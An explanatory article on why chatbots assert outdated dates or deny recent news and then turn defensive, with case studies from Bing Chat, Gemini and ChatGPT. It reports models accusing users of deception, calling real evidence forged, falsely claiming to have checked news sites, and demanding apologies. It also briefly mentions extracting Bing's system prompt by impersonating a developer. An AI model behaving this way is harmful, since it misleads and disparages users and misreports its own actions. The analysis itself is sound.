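# Why chatbots turn defensive in disputes over the date and recent facts

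## How a chatbot knows what day it is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. A language model has no clock, so it has to get the date from its training or from the text it is given, and sometimes that date is wrong. In some conversations, a chatbot has insisted on the wrong year or denied well-documented news, then accused the user who corrected it of confusion, trickery or bad faith. Microsoft's Bing Chat did this in February 2023 and Google's Gemini 3 did it in late 2025. Words like "accuse" and "defensive" describe the text a model produces, without implying anything about feelings.

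### Why the model is always behind

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and much else on the way. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pre-trained on large, diverse datasets and then underwent substantial post-training.

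Both stages work by adjusting the model's weights, the great mass of numbers that determine what it writes. When training ends, the developer stops adjusting them. Talking to the chatbot does not change them, so a user who corrects the date today has taught the model nothing for tomorrow. (Some products save notes from earlier chats and paste them into later ones, but those notes are text in the conversation and leave the weights alone.)

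The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model can learn of later events, called post-cutoff events, only from the conversation or from a search. For example, according to Anthropic's specification page *Claude Opus 5*, the model's training data runs to May 2026, and the company released the model on July 24, 2026, and will not retire it before July 24, 2027. Counting from the end of May, the model was nearly eight weeks out of date on its first day and will be almost fourteen months out of date by the earliest possible retirement date.

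No developer can eliminate this gap, because a company has to stop collecting text before it can finish training on it, and then it has to test the result. Retraining is also expensive. Stuff's *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* explains that a training run takes weeks or months of computing, so companies update in batches and sell each batch as a new version. The gap grows daily until the next version comes out.

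A model's knowledge also becomes less reliable in the last months before its cutoff. Anthropic released an older Opus model on November 24, 2025, and lists its training data as running up to August 2025 but its knowledge as reliable only up to May 2025. A likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so when the developer collects the text, less has been written about the most recent months than about earlier ones.

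### Four routes for the date

**Inference from training.** A model given no other information about the date can only infer it from its training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as current in two ways. They gave models an opening such as "In 1960 there", varied the year, and noted when the next verb switched from "was" or "were" to "is", "are" or "will". They call the year of the switch the associative current year. They also prompted the models to name the current year, using ten different wordings, and call the average answer the declarative current year.

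Across 13 models with pre-training only, the associative year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. Models at that stage were much worse at naming the year. The smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had training data up to December 2023, but its answers averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years with the wording of the prompt. After the first step of post-training, the same model answered 2023 every time, and the average probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%.

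So post-training produces a model that readily names a year close to its training cutoff. For a model like Claude Opus 5, a guess of "2026" would become wrong at the start of 2027 and stay wrong for as long as the model was in use.

**The system prompt** is text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it often includes the current date. A date given by the system prompt or the user is a stated date, as opposed to one the model infers. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, published in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026; title in Indonesian, prompt in English), has a slot that software fills with the date and time. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as a highly informed person in May 2026 would if talking to someone from the date in the slot, and to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot check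 without a search.

OpenAI follows a similar pattern in its guide to the message format for its gpt-oss models. The sample system message gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of June 28, 2025, so the model can work out that it is a year behind. The cutoff line is also useful by itself. In a forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing for the company confirmed that OpenAI adds a sentence about the cutoff for GPT-4o mini, an older model, and explained that without it the model is more likely to get the past year's events wrong.

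Operators can supply news in the same way. Claude 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Simon Willison, who compares successive versions of these prompts, explains that the model would deny this without the sentence. He attributes the denial to the model's cutoff and to what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. However, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data for Claude Opus 4.6 up to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. A model can still get an event wrong when it happened before the cutoff, because the training data contains more text from before the event.

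Not every conversation comes with such a prompt. Anthropic uses one on its website and in its apps, but Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. Those companies write their own prompts and may leave out the date.

A model can also name the year stated in its prompt and still write as though it were an earlier one. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the line "The current year is" plus a target year into the system prompt of a small OLMo 2 model and tried 351 targets between 1900 and 2250. A version trained on such lines in post-training named the target year in 94.6% of cases, and a version without that training did so in 50.7%. Their verb tenses switched at the target year in only 1.7% and 1.4% of cases, respectively. Results for larger models varied. Qwen3.5-27B named the stated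 year every time and matched its tenses to it for 53.3% of targets, the best tense result in the study, while Gemma3-27B named the stated year for only 29.6%. Targets like 1900 and 2250 are a much harder test than a real prompt, which has to bridge only a year or so, and verb tense is an indirect measure of what a model treats as the present.

A user can tell the model the date by typing it. The model cannot check it independently, and users sometimes type false dates as a joke, as a test or for a story. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's guide ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. The ranking applies only to instructions, but a model that extended it to facts would trust a date in a system or developer message over one from a user.

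A chatbot can get the date from a search result, such as a web page dated that morning. This gives it evidence from outside both its training and the user's message. Developers treat search as an add-on to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026 and lists web search among the tools it supports.

A chatbot with a web search tool does not always use it. Search routing is the automatic decision whether to run a web search before answering. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, explains that companies ration searches because each one uses computing power and slows the reply. Their routing systems therefore base the decision on signals from the prompt and its context, using rules that the companies do not disclose, and the decision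 is sometimes wrong.

### Stubbornness, sycophancy and defensive behavior

A model can make two opposite mistakes when it is given a date or a piece of news that conflicts with its training. One is stubbornness, which is keeping a false claim after being given good reason to drop it. In March 2027, for example, a model would be stubborn if it still said the year was 2026 after seeing a news page with the current date. The other is sycophancy, which is giving up a true claim or endorsing a false one to please the user, such as agreeing that it is 2041 when the user says so for fun.

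A user's unsupported claim is weak evidence, and a model that replies that it cannot confirm an event after its cutoff is neither stubborn nor sycophantic. A date in the system prompt or a page from a search is much stronger evidence, and rejecting either is harder to justify.

Developers have to keep chatbots from giving in too easily without making them resist valid corrections. Anthropic listed flattering users or agreeing with them too readily among eight kinds of misleading behavior when it had another AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to own its mistakes but also warns against excessive apology and "surrender". Training that only discouraged giving in could plausibly make a model harder to correct when it is wrong.

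Defensive behavior is stubbornness combined with explaining away the evidence or faulting the user's competence or motives. A chatbot that only repeats a wrong year is stubborn, but it becomes defensive if it adds that the user's phone must be faulty or that the user must be lying.

### A scale for the cases

The disputes vary considerably in severity, and the five-step scale below makes them easier to compare. The scale was created for this reference and is not an established research instrument.

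1. **A wrong statement.** The model gives an outdated year or denies a post-cutoff event, and nobody has yet challenged it.
2. **Repetition after correction.** The user supplies the right year or the news, and the model restates its claim.
3. **Explaining away the evidence.** The model dismisses a news page, a screenshot or a device's clock as an error, a forgery, a test or fiction.
4. **Accusing the user.** The model attributes the disagreement to the user's confusion, dishonesty or bad faith.
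5. **Demanding an apology or ending the conversation.** The model makes further help depend on the user backing down, or refuses to go on.

Each case is rated at the highest step its transcript shows, even if it skips lower ones. Two replies in the CJR article, both first published by the magazine *Wired*, show the lower end of the scale. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT answered a question about the capture with "That didn’t happen", which is step one. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture, and added that any sensational claims the user had seen likely came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. That reply is at step three, but it isn't defensive in the strict sense because no one had yet corrected the chatbot.

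### Two questions, four explanations

Every chatbot has a training cutoff, so any chatbot can get the date wrong, but the cutoff doesn't explain why some become accusatory. ChatGPT's reply on Maduro was flatly false but contained no accusations. A model corrected about the date could also just thank the user and carry on.

To find out why a model is wrong, one can give it the date or a working search and see whether the error goes away. Finding out why it accuses the user would take a different test, which keeps the error in place and changes something else, such as the instructions, the post-training or the tone of the conversation so far, to see whether the accusations stop.

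Four explanations compete:

- **A missing date or search.** Nobody gave the model the current date, or no search ran, and it fell back on its training.
- **An old year in the weights.** Training fixed an earlier year so firmly in the model that a stated date only partly displaces it.
- **Careful reasoning from an outdated premise.** The model takes the old year as given and draws sensible conclusions from it, among them that a page from the "future" is probably fake and the person presenting it is mistaken or up to something.
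- **A persona carried along by an argument.** Post-training and the system prompt give the model a character, and once the exchange reads like a quarrel, the likeliest next line for that character is more quarrel.

The missing date and the old year in the weights mainly explain the error. The persona account addresses the hostility but explains little about why the model had the wrong year. Only the careful-reasoning account addresses both questions substantially, as an attempt to derive the model's suspicion of the user from the outdated year.

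## The disputes on record, from Bing Chat in 2023 to ChatGPT in 2026

### Bing Chat and the Avatar showtimes, February 2023

The earliest of these disputes began when a Reddit user, Curious_Evolver, asked Bing's new chatbot where Avatar was showing that day. Microsoft had announced the chatbot a week before as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, and was letting people in from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI and could search the web and summarize what it found. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces most of the conversation.

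Bing first took the question to be about the 2009 film. When the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, Bing replied that it was not showing because it was not out yet, and gave its release date as December 16, 2022. The film had already been in cinemas for about eight weeks. When the user asked for the current date, Bing correctly gave it as February 12, 2023.

According to Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023), the user answered that the film must then be out already. Bing disagreed. It had both dates right but put them in the wrong order: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*).

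The user asked how 2022 could be in the future if it was 2023. Bing agreed that it could not. Its true claim about the year now contradicted its false claim about the film, and Bing gave up the true one. It apologized for a mistake in its previous answer, wrote that the date was really February 12, 2022, and told the user to wait about ten months for the film.

The argument then turned to the year. When the user repeated that it was 2023, Bing recommended checking the date on a device or another reliable source, and added that the user might be "confused or mistaken". The user's phone showed 2023. In its next message, Bing said the phone might be malfunctioning, have the wrong settings, or have a virus or a bug that was changing the date.

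The user then suggested that Bing was wrong because it was new. Bing said it had been around since 2009, which is true of the search engine but not the chatbot. It also claimed access to "the web, the news, the calendar, and the time", and offered to show evidence that the year was 2022. The user asked for trust instead of the evidence, and Bing replied, in part, "You are wasting my time and yours." When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, Bing said it sounded assertive and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn".

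The user next offered Bing reasons to believe that the year was 2022, evidently meaning 2023. Taken literally, the offer supported Bing's own position, but Bing turned it down. It wrote that the user had been "wrong, confused, and rude", and contrasted this with its own conduct as "a good Bing". Bing may have understood what the user meant, as a person would, but its reply was about the user's behavior and did not mention the year.

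When the user said they had good intentions, Bing replied that the user had tried to deceive, confuse and annoy it. The user asked what would help Bing believe them, and Bing listed three choices: admit the mistake and apologize, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Bing said it would end the conversation itself if the user chose none of them. Two of the choices appeared as buttons below the message, and one read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior". The exchange reaches step five, the top of the scale.

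### What Bing's prompt contained

Several users got the chatbot to print its system prompt, in which it was codenamed Sydney. Willison reproduces a copy that Marvin von Hagen obtained by posing as an OpenAI developer. Models can invent documents like this, but this one is unlikely to be invented because other people extracted almost the same text by different methods.

According to the prompt, the model's internal knowledge is "only current until some point in the year of 2021", and web searches help bring it up to date. The model should always search when a user is looking for information, and may run up to three searches per turn. It should also suggest a next message for the user after every reply, so the apology button was probably one of these routine suggestions, based on the quarrel.

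Von Hagen's copy contains no current date, but *Sydney (Bing Search) Full Prompt Preamble*, a longer unofficial copy that bigeagle posted online, does. Its instructions are followed by a sample conversation and then the live one that the model has to continue. Each conversation opens with a line giving its start time, dated October 30, 2022, in the sample and December 19, 2022, in the live one. If Microsoft still used this format in February, the model received the correct date at the start of each conversation. That would explain how it could name the exact day, which it could not have learned in training.

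The same format suggests one way the error could have begun. The sample is dated October 30, 2022, before the film's December 16 release, so a model that mixed up the two timestamps could give the current date correctly when asked and still treat the film as upcoming. This is speculative, because the live conversation in bigeagle's copy took place almost two months before the Avatar exchange and Microsoft may have changed the sample in between. A simpler possibility is that the model relied on text from before the release, either in its training data or on an old web page. It is unknown whether Bing searched for the film.

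Neither possibility fully explains why Bing settled on 2022. A model that fell back on the end of its training would more naturally have answered 2021. But February 2022 is the last February before December 16, 2022. The new date kept the day and month and changed only the year, which had contradicted the claim about the film. Willison concludes that Bing made up the date to justify itself, and the order of the replies supports him. A missing date cannot account for the wrong year, which seems to have come from the argument itself.

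### Attempts to repeat the Bing exchange

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, saw the Reddit post and tried the same thing with another film. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* (2023) reports that Bing denied that the second *Black Panther* film, which came out on November 11, 2022, had been released. When Hutchins objected that it was already 2023, Bing again gave a specific day with the wrong year, replying that it was February 14, 2022, and that he was a year ahead of himself. After he accused it of gaslighting him, it wrote, "You are the one who is confused or delusional."

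Another Reddit user tested the Avatar question, and Bing gave the date as February 12, 2023, and kept to it. When the user pointed out that it was now admitting its earlier mistake, Bing replied, according to Business Today, "I was right all along. You thought it was 2022 but it is not." It then told the user to update their calendar. Bing blamed the user even though it had the year right, which is a reason to doubt that the wrong year alone caused the accusations. However, this is a single anonymous report from someone trying to provoke the chatbot.

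Some journalists doubted the original screenshots. Business Today warned that the whole post could be fake, and PC Gamer would not take it at face value. Willison thought the post was genuine because it fitted other strange conversations with Bing and the poster's comment history looked like an ordinary user's. Hutchins's test supports his view, since Hutchins is a named person who got much the same behavior from a different question.

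When Pringle showed a Microsoft spokesperson examples of the chatbot's replies, the spokesperson did not dispute the exchange and said the company expected mistakes during a preview and needed user feedback to find them. The transcript ends with Bing's ultimatum. Business Today reports that someone later posted on Twitter that the error had been fixed, with a screenshot of Bing apologizing for the confusion. Microsoft later limited the length of chats. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 511, *Microsoft's Bing Failed to Fetch Movie Showtimes Results Due to Date Confusion*.

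### Gemini 2.5 and the faulty clock, spring 2025

Two years later, people posting on Google's developer forum described a politer version of the problem. Gemini 2.5 writes out its reasoning in a trace before it replies, and users could read this trace to see how the model dealt with a correction.

In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user fixing a script with the model's help noticed that its reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine. The user asked what day it thought it was. Gemini apologized for a "complete error" but still treated April 3, 2025 as a future date, writing that it was only about a year away and so not *far* in the future.

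The user then stated that it was April 3, 2025 today. In its reasoning, Gemini compared this with what it called its "internal clock and data", which pointed to April 2024, and listed possible reasons for the mismatch:

- The user had made a typing error, which it rated most likely.
- The user genuinely believed that it was 2025, which it rated less likely.
- The user was testing it.
- The user's system clock was wrong.

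The list did not include an error by Gemini itself. Gemini has no internal clock, as another forum member pointed out, so it was treating a guess from its training as a clock reading and looking for the fault elsewhere.

The model held firmly to the wrong year and considered whether the user was testing it, but its reply was friendly. Its reasoning included a plan to mention the clock "without being accusatory", and the reply did so, suggesting a mix-up or a clock set forward. It also restated that the year was 2024 and offered to get on with the script. This reaches only step three of the scale.

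Evidence from outside the conversation did not always help. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was March 29, 2025, and the model treated this as a hypothetical future. The user sent a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and Gemini called that hypothetical too. It described Donald Trump's presidency as "speculative". The user's application had a plugin for reading web pages, so they gave Gemini a link to a clock website. Gemini said it had read the page and that the date shown was in May 2024.

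A working clock site could not have shown a date ten months old. Either the plugin delivered an outdated copy of the page, or the model never received the page and made up the result. The same puzzle appears in *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?* (2025). The poster had uploaded four documents about events in early 2025, including an NPR article and a Wikipedia page, and had told Gemini that the date was March 31, 2025. Gemini replied that it had checked the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and a clock website, and that the date was June 20, 2024. It also treated its failure to open a web page from 2025 as evidence that 2025 had not arrived.

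The model described these documents as consistent with one another and did not call them fake. It referred to "two different temporal reference points" and used the documents' contents in the user's analysis as if the events had happened, but added notes about the discrepancy. In other windows, the same user saw the dates June 11, 2024 and June 19, 2025, and wondered whether Google was serving the model old copies of web pages. The problem went away when the user signed up for a trial of the paid service, but the cause remains unclear because the trial could have changed the model's tools, its prompt or both.

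*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025) closely resembles the start of the Avatar exchange. Gemini reviewed a long document and correctly gave the current date as April 3, 2025. It then objected that the document described events from January to March 2025 as past, including fires in southern California and US government actions. Gemini asked whether the text was meant as a scenario set in the near future. If not, it recommended rewriting those events as "future possibilities" or projections.

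Like Bing, the model named the right date but still treated earlier events as if they were in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a similar mismatch between the year a model names and the tenses it uses. So asking a chatbot for the date is a poor test of whether it will reason correctly from that date.

Forum members disagreed about whether putting the date in the system prompt would solve the problem. One, in *Time craziness from the past*, recommended adding a line such as "Today is April 1, 2025". Another tried this with April 15, but the model did not use that date when asked for the date. The first then posted a test from April 17 in which Gemini 2.5, given the date in the system prompt, stated it correctly and calculated that a 20-day experiment begun on April 1 had three days left. The two posters asked nearly the same question within days of each other and got opposite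 results, but neither described their settings fully enough to explain why.

The mistake also wasted people's time. A contributor to *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* asked for help with a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. The model kept attributing the fault to a wrong date in the user's environment, and the user looked for that cause before realizing that the model's own date was wrong. Another user shared a security camera picture, and Gemini responded that the picture's year was wrong. The user played along and eventually persuaded Gemini that they were sending it information from the future, which let the model accept the evidence without changing its own date.

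Similar reports continued into 2026. *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* (raoul, January 2026) describes showing a picture of a log with a 2026 date to a model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. The model assumed the log had a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity found that Gemini had made up links as references for a web page about a war. Gemini said it had done this because it assumed 2026 was still in the future. When the user made the same request on the ordinary Gemini website, they received several current, working links.

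### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy, November 2025

Google's models were not always polite. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, had early access to Gemini 3. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports that, the day before the public launch, the model insisted to him that it was still 2024. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, quotes at length from Karpathy's X post about the conversation.

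When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were all fake. It accused him of using generative AI to get past its challenges. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed what it called the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that the images were AI-generated.

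This is step four, because the model accused Karpathy of deceiving it. It also shows how evidence can make such a dispute worse. Each new item gave the model more to find fault with, and a user who produced so much of it could look more like a determined trickster.

Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. After he turned it on, the model ran a search and reversed its position. According to Storyboard18 (2025), it confirmed the date from current headlines, acknowledged that its internal clock had been wrong and apologized.

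He had already shown Gemini 3 search results, but he had supplied those himself, while the later ones came from a search tool that the model called. Trusting the later results more is reasonable, since a user can forge a screenshot but has much less control over what a search tool returns. A cautious model without search could have replied that it couldn't check the date, and left open whether the articles were real. Gemini 3 instead claimed that genuine pages contained proof of forgery.

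Karpathy's account leaves the role of the system prompt uncertain. He thought he might have been given an earlier version of the model with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt stated an old date, the model was sticking to what its operator had told it, but if it stated no date, the model was relying on its training.

Other users had trouble even when the model was given the correct date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes summaries of the model's reasoning. They describe this as an "implied future date," place the real world in 2023 or 2024, and treat her newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario." They also express doubt that GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was a real model. Gemini 3 then returned the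 edits she had asked for without mentioning any of this.

Blair knew about the doubts only because she read the reasoning. Another user, Williawa, reported that Gemini questioned the date in a substantial share of coding sessions and sometimes rejected the results of its own web searches. A commenter on a separate post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, wrote that they often saw similar reasoning from the model. Search ended the dispute with Karpathy, but these reports suggest that it does not always end such disputes.

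*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* criticizes Gemini 3 for being too ready to flatter users and reverse itself, so the model was not obstinate in general. The review also reports a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. When Gemini 3 did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A model that so rarely declines to answer is likely to name a year when it should express doubt.

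### Maduro and Mamdani, 2026

In the next two cases, the models wrongly denied that a news event had happened. *Wired* asked four assistants its question about Maduro's capture on January 3, 2026, the day he was captured. ChatGPT and Perplexity gave the denials quoted earlier, and the Tow Center later repeated the question.

Perplexity's answer shows that a chatbot can explain away the news even without a heated conversation. However, it cast doubt only on what the user had read, not on the user's honesty. The denials were also easier to make than a denial of the year, because a claim that the United States has just seized a foreign president sounds improbable to anyone who has not heard the news, whereas a new year is certain to arrive.

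In April 2026, Abe Gurko described a dispute with ChatGPT over Zohran Mamdani, who had become mayor of New York on January 1. ChatGPT denied that Mamdani was mayor, conceded that he was, and then denied it again.

Unlike the model in Karpathy's case, which changed its position once and apologized, this one went back to its old claim. A correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the old claim can return whenever the correction has too little influence on the next reply. Bing's first few answers also went from a correct date to a wrong one, but the user's questions prompted that change.

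### The cases compared

Most of these cases come from users' own screenshots or accounts. People tend to post the conversations that go strangely, so the cases show that such disputes happen, but not how often.

In the table, a date can come from the system prompt, the user or both. The last column shows what ended the dispute, if there was one.

| Case | Stated date | Search | Evidence offered | Highest step | What ended it |
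|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat on *Avatar*, February 2023 | Probably in the prompt; also from the user | Unknown | The date on the user's phone | 5 | Unknown; the transcript stops at the ultimatum |
| Bing Chat on *Black Panther*, February 2023 | Probably in the prompt; the user gave the year | Unknown | The user's word | 4 | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 and the phone screenshot, March 2025 | From the user | Plugin for reading web pages | Screenshot, clock website, news | 3 | Unknown |
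| Gemini 2.5 and the uploaded articles, March 2025 | From the user | Unknown; the model claimed to have checked the web | Four documents about events in 2025 | 2 | The problem stopped after the user began a paid-service trial |
| Gemini 2.5 and the script, April 2025 | From the user; prompt unknown | Unknown | Dates in the script's output | 3 | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 and the document review, April 2025 | Yes, source unknown | Unknown | Dated events and citations in the document | 3, as a question | No dispute followed |
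| Gemini 3 and Karpathy, November 2025 | From the user; the prompt may have been out of date | Off, then on | Articles, images, Wikipedia entries, search results | 4 | Karpathy turned on search |
| Gemini 3 and Blair's newsletter, November 2025 | In the prompt, and correct | Unknown | The newsletter itself | 3, in the reasoning only | No dispute; the model did the editing |
| ChatGPT on Maduro, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None | 1 | No dispute |
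| Perplexity on Maduro, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None | 3 | No dispute |
| ChatGPT on Mamdani, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least 2 | Unknown; the model conceded once, then relapsed |

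## The view that the date was missing or the search was not run

Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 stopped when he turned on search. The model then accepted headlines it had called fake, though nothing else had changed as far as his account shows. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* adds that Gemini 3 had no training data from 2025.

His experience is good evidence for the simplest of the four explanations, that these disputes come from faults in the product around the model. A model with neither a date nor a search can't work out the year by reasoning harder. On this view, whoever left out the date or skipped the search caused the dispute, and providing the date or running the search should end it.

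### The Maduro question, asked twice

The Tow Center based its version of this argument on *Wired*'s question about Maduro. *Wired* called the false answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff in September 2024, more than fifteen months before Maduro's capture.

On January 5, two days after *Wired*'s test, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched the web and answered correctly, CJR reports. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center argued that ChatGPT would have kept giving outdated answers if its training cutoff had been the real limit, so the fault must be that it is inconsistent about when it searches.

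Two answers on different days can't show why a search ran the second time. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, says he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from *Wired* and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. He believes AI companies use large numbers of people to correct such errors one at a time. Commenters on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* also reported correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. By then there was far more coverage to find, which may have affected the routing.

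A repair, a surge in news coverage or simple inconsistency could each explain the Tow Center's result. A lasting repair is the hardest to reconcile with later events, because ChatGPT was still denying the capture in a conversation that In That Howling Infinite published in April 2026 in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026). But none of the three explanations involves retraining, so the Tow Center's main point is unaffected.

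The assistants are easier to compare on the first morning, when *Wired* questioned all four a little before 9 am Eastern time, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Marcus, Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake. All four models had finished training before the capture, so the cutoff alone can't explain why two answered correctly and two did not.

### Expected behavior or product defect

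*Wired* advised users to remember that, because of the cutoff, chatbots are likely to be stuck in the past. Marcus, whom *Wired* quoted, said the same of "pure LLMs", meaning language models without search or other added tools. He thinks those tools vary in reliability.

The Tow Center replied that companies don't sell pure language models. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question, and Perplexity promises content from the web in real time. The Tow Center called it a "product defect" when such a product fails to search for a plain question about current events. It also objected that *Wired*'s advice makes users responsible for anticipating a routing failure, even though they can't see or control the signals behind it.

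The Tow Center's position is stronger, because people were using a product that could search. The cutoff still matters, since it determines which outdated answer appears when no search runs. But neither label addresses a Slashdot commenter's objection that the chatbots claimed to know things that were false, when they could have said they didn't know about recent events. A skipped search leaves ChatGPT without current information, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT wrote a flat denial when it could have said that its information ended in 2024.

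Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the query as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing power, so the answer could be based on old data. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which suggests that its information was weeks or months old.

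If the question's wording triggered the flag, questions about the most surprising news would be the most likely to get poor answers, because they look like hoaxes until someone checks. However, internet companies also use "fraud" to mean fake accounts and automated traffic, and if that was the meaning here, the subject of the question may have been irrelevant. Dwyer's statement is a company's account of its own mistake, with no outside confirmation.

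### How a product decides whether to search

When Google began letting developers connect Gemini to its search engine in October 2024, it described in unusual detail how prompts were routed to search. *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) explains that the system gave each prompt a score between 0 and 1, higher when a search was more likely to help. Developers could set the threshold for searching, which was 0.3 by default. Google charged them $35 per 1,000 searched queries.

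According to Google's documentation, the product searched when a question's score equaled or exceeded the threshold. If the score was lower, the model could still answer, but without a search. At the default threshold of 0.3, the model would answer a question that scored 0.29 from its training data, without current web pages.

This scheme applied to the Gemini 1.5 models. In the forum thread *googleSearchRetrieval on gemini 2 flash*, a developer asked how to make the next generation search every time and learned that the threshold did not work with those models. According to Google's current documentation, the model itself analyzes the prompt, determines whether a search could improve the answer, and writes the search queries.

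That arrangement has an obvious weakness, because the model has to decide whether there is news to search for without having that news. A question about today's weather clearly needs a search. But when *Wired* asked why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro, a model trained on text up to September 2024 could have taken the premise to be false and corrected it from memory. The Tow Center likewise suggests that a model might wrongly infer that its training is enough to answer a question.

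Other companies disclose less. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can start a search themselves from the tools menu, within their plan's limits. SALT.agency, a firm that analyzes how websites appear in AI answers, examined data that ChatGPT sends to the browser and found that each message had a label showing how the system had classified the request. Perplexity's developer interface has a similar "search classifier" as an optional setting, according to the documentation of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

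Even when a search runs, the pages may be old. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organizations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT uses copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored instead of running a live search. These copies don't include news published after they were stored.

A chatbot's use of search can also change without any action by the user. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search* reports that the average number of websites cited per answer fell by a fifth when OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model on March 4, 2026. The drop shows how much a change of model can affect how widely ChatGPT draws on the web, though it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT searches.

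### Products without a date

Adding a date to a prompt is much simpler than routing. The operator's software reads a clock and adds a line such as "Today's date: Sunday Jun 14, 2026".

Developers still have to include that step. In Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, it is an optional setting called "add_datetime_to_context", which the example in Agno's *Grounding with Gemini* turns on separately from search. Search is also optional for developers, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. Two products can therefore run the same model and differ in whether it has the date, a search tool, both or neither.

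Google's products seem to have differed in this way. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that the ordinary Gemini website gave the correct date, while the same model in AI Studio kept giving the date as May 2024. Another forum member explained that models on the website have tools such as search, but models in AI Studio have none unless the user enables them. A third disagreed, saying that AI Studio had supplied current data until a few days earlier and that Google must have broken or disabled that feature. AI Studio may have changed more than once, since a user in *Google AI studio gives wrong date* (2026) complained that it was secretly adding "here and now" information to prompts.

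The same difference could explain why Gemini made up links in the coding tool Antigravity while the website found real ones. The user who reported it guessed that Google had trained the coding model differently. A missing search tool would be enough to cause this, though the report does not establish the cause.

In June 2025, a user of the AI code editor Cursor asked its agent, through the messaging app Slack, to update the year in a license file. *Cursor Slack Background Agent thinks its 2024* (2025) reports that the agent hesitated, apparently because it had not received the current date. Hesitating was a reasonable response, and it shows that a missing date does not always lead to a false claim.

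### Cursor and the wrong year, 2026

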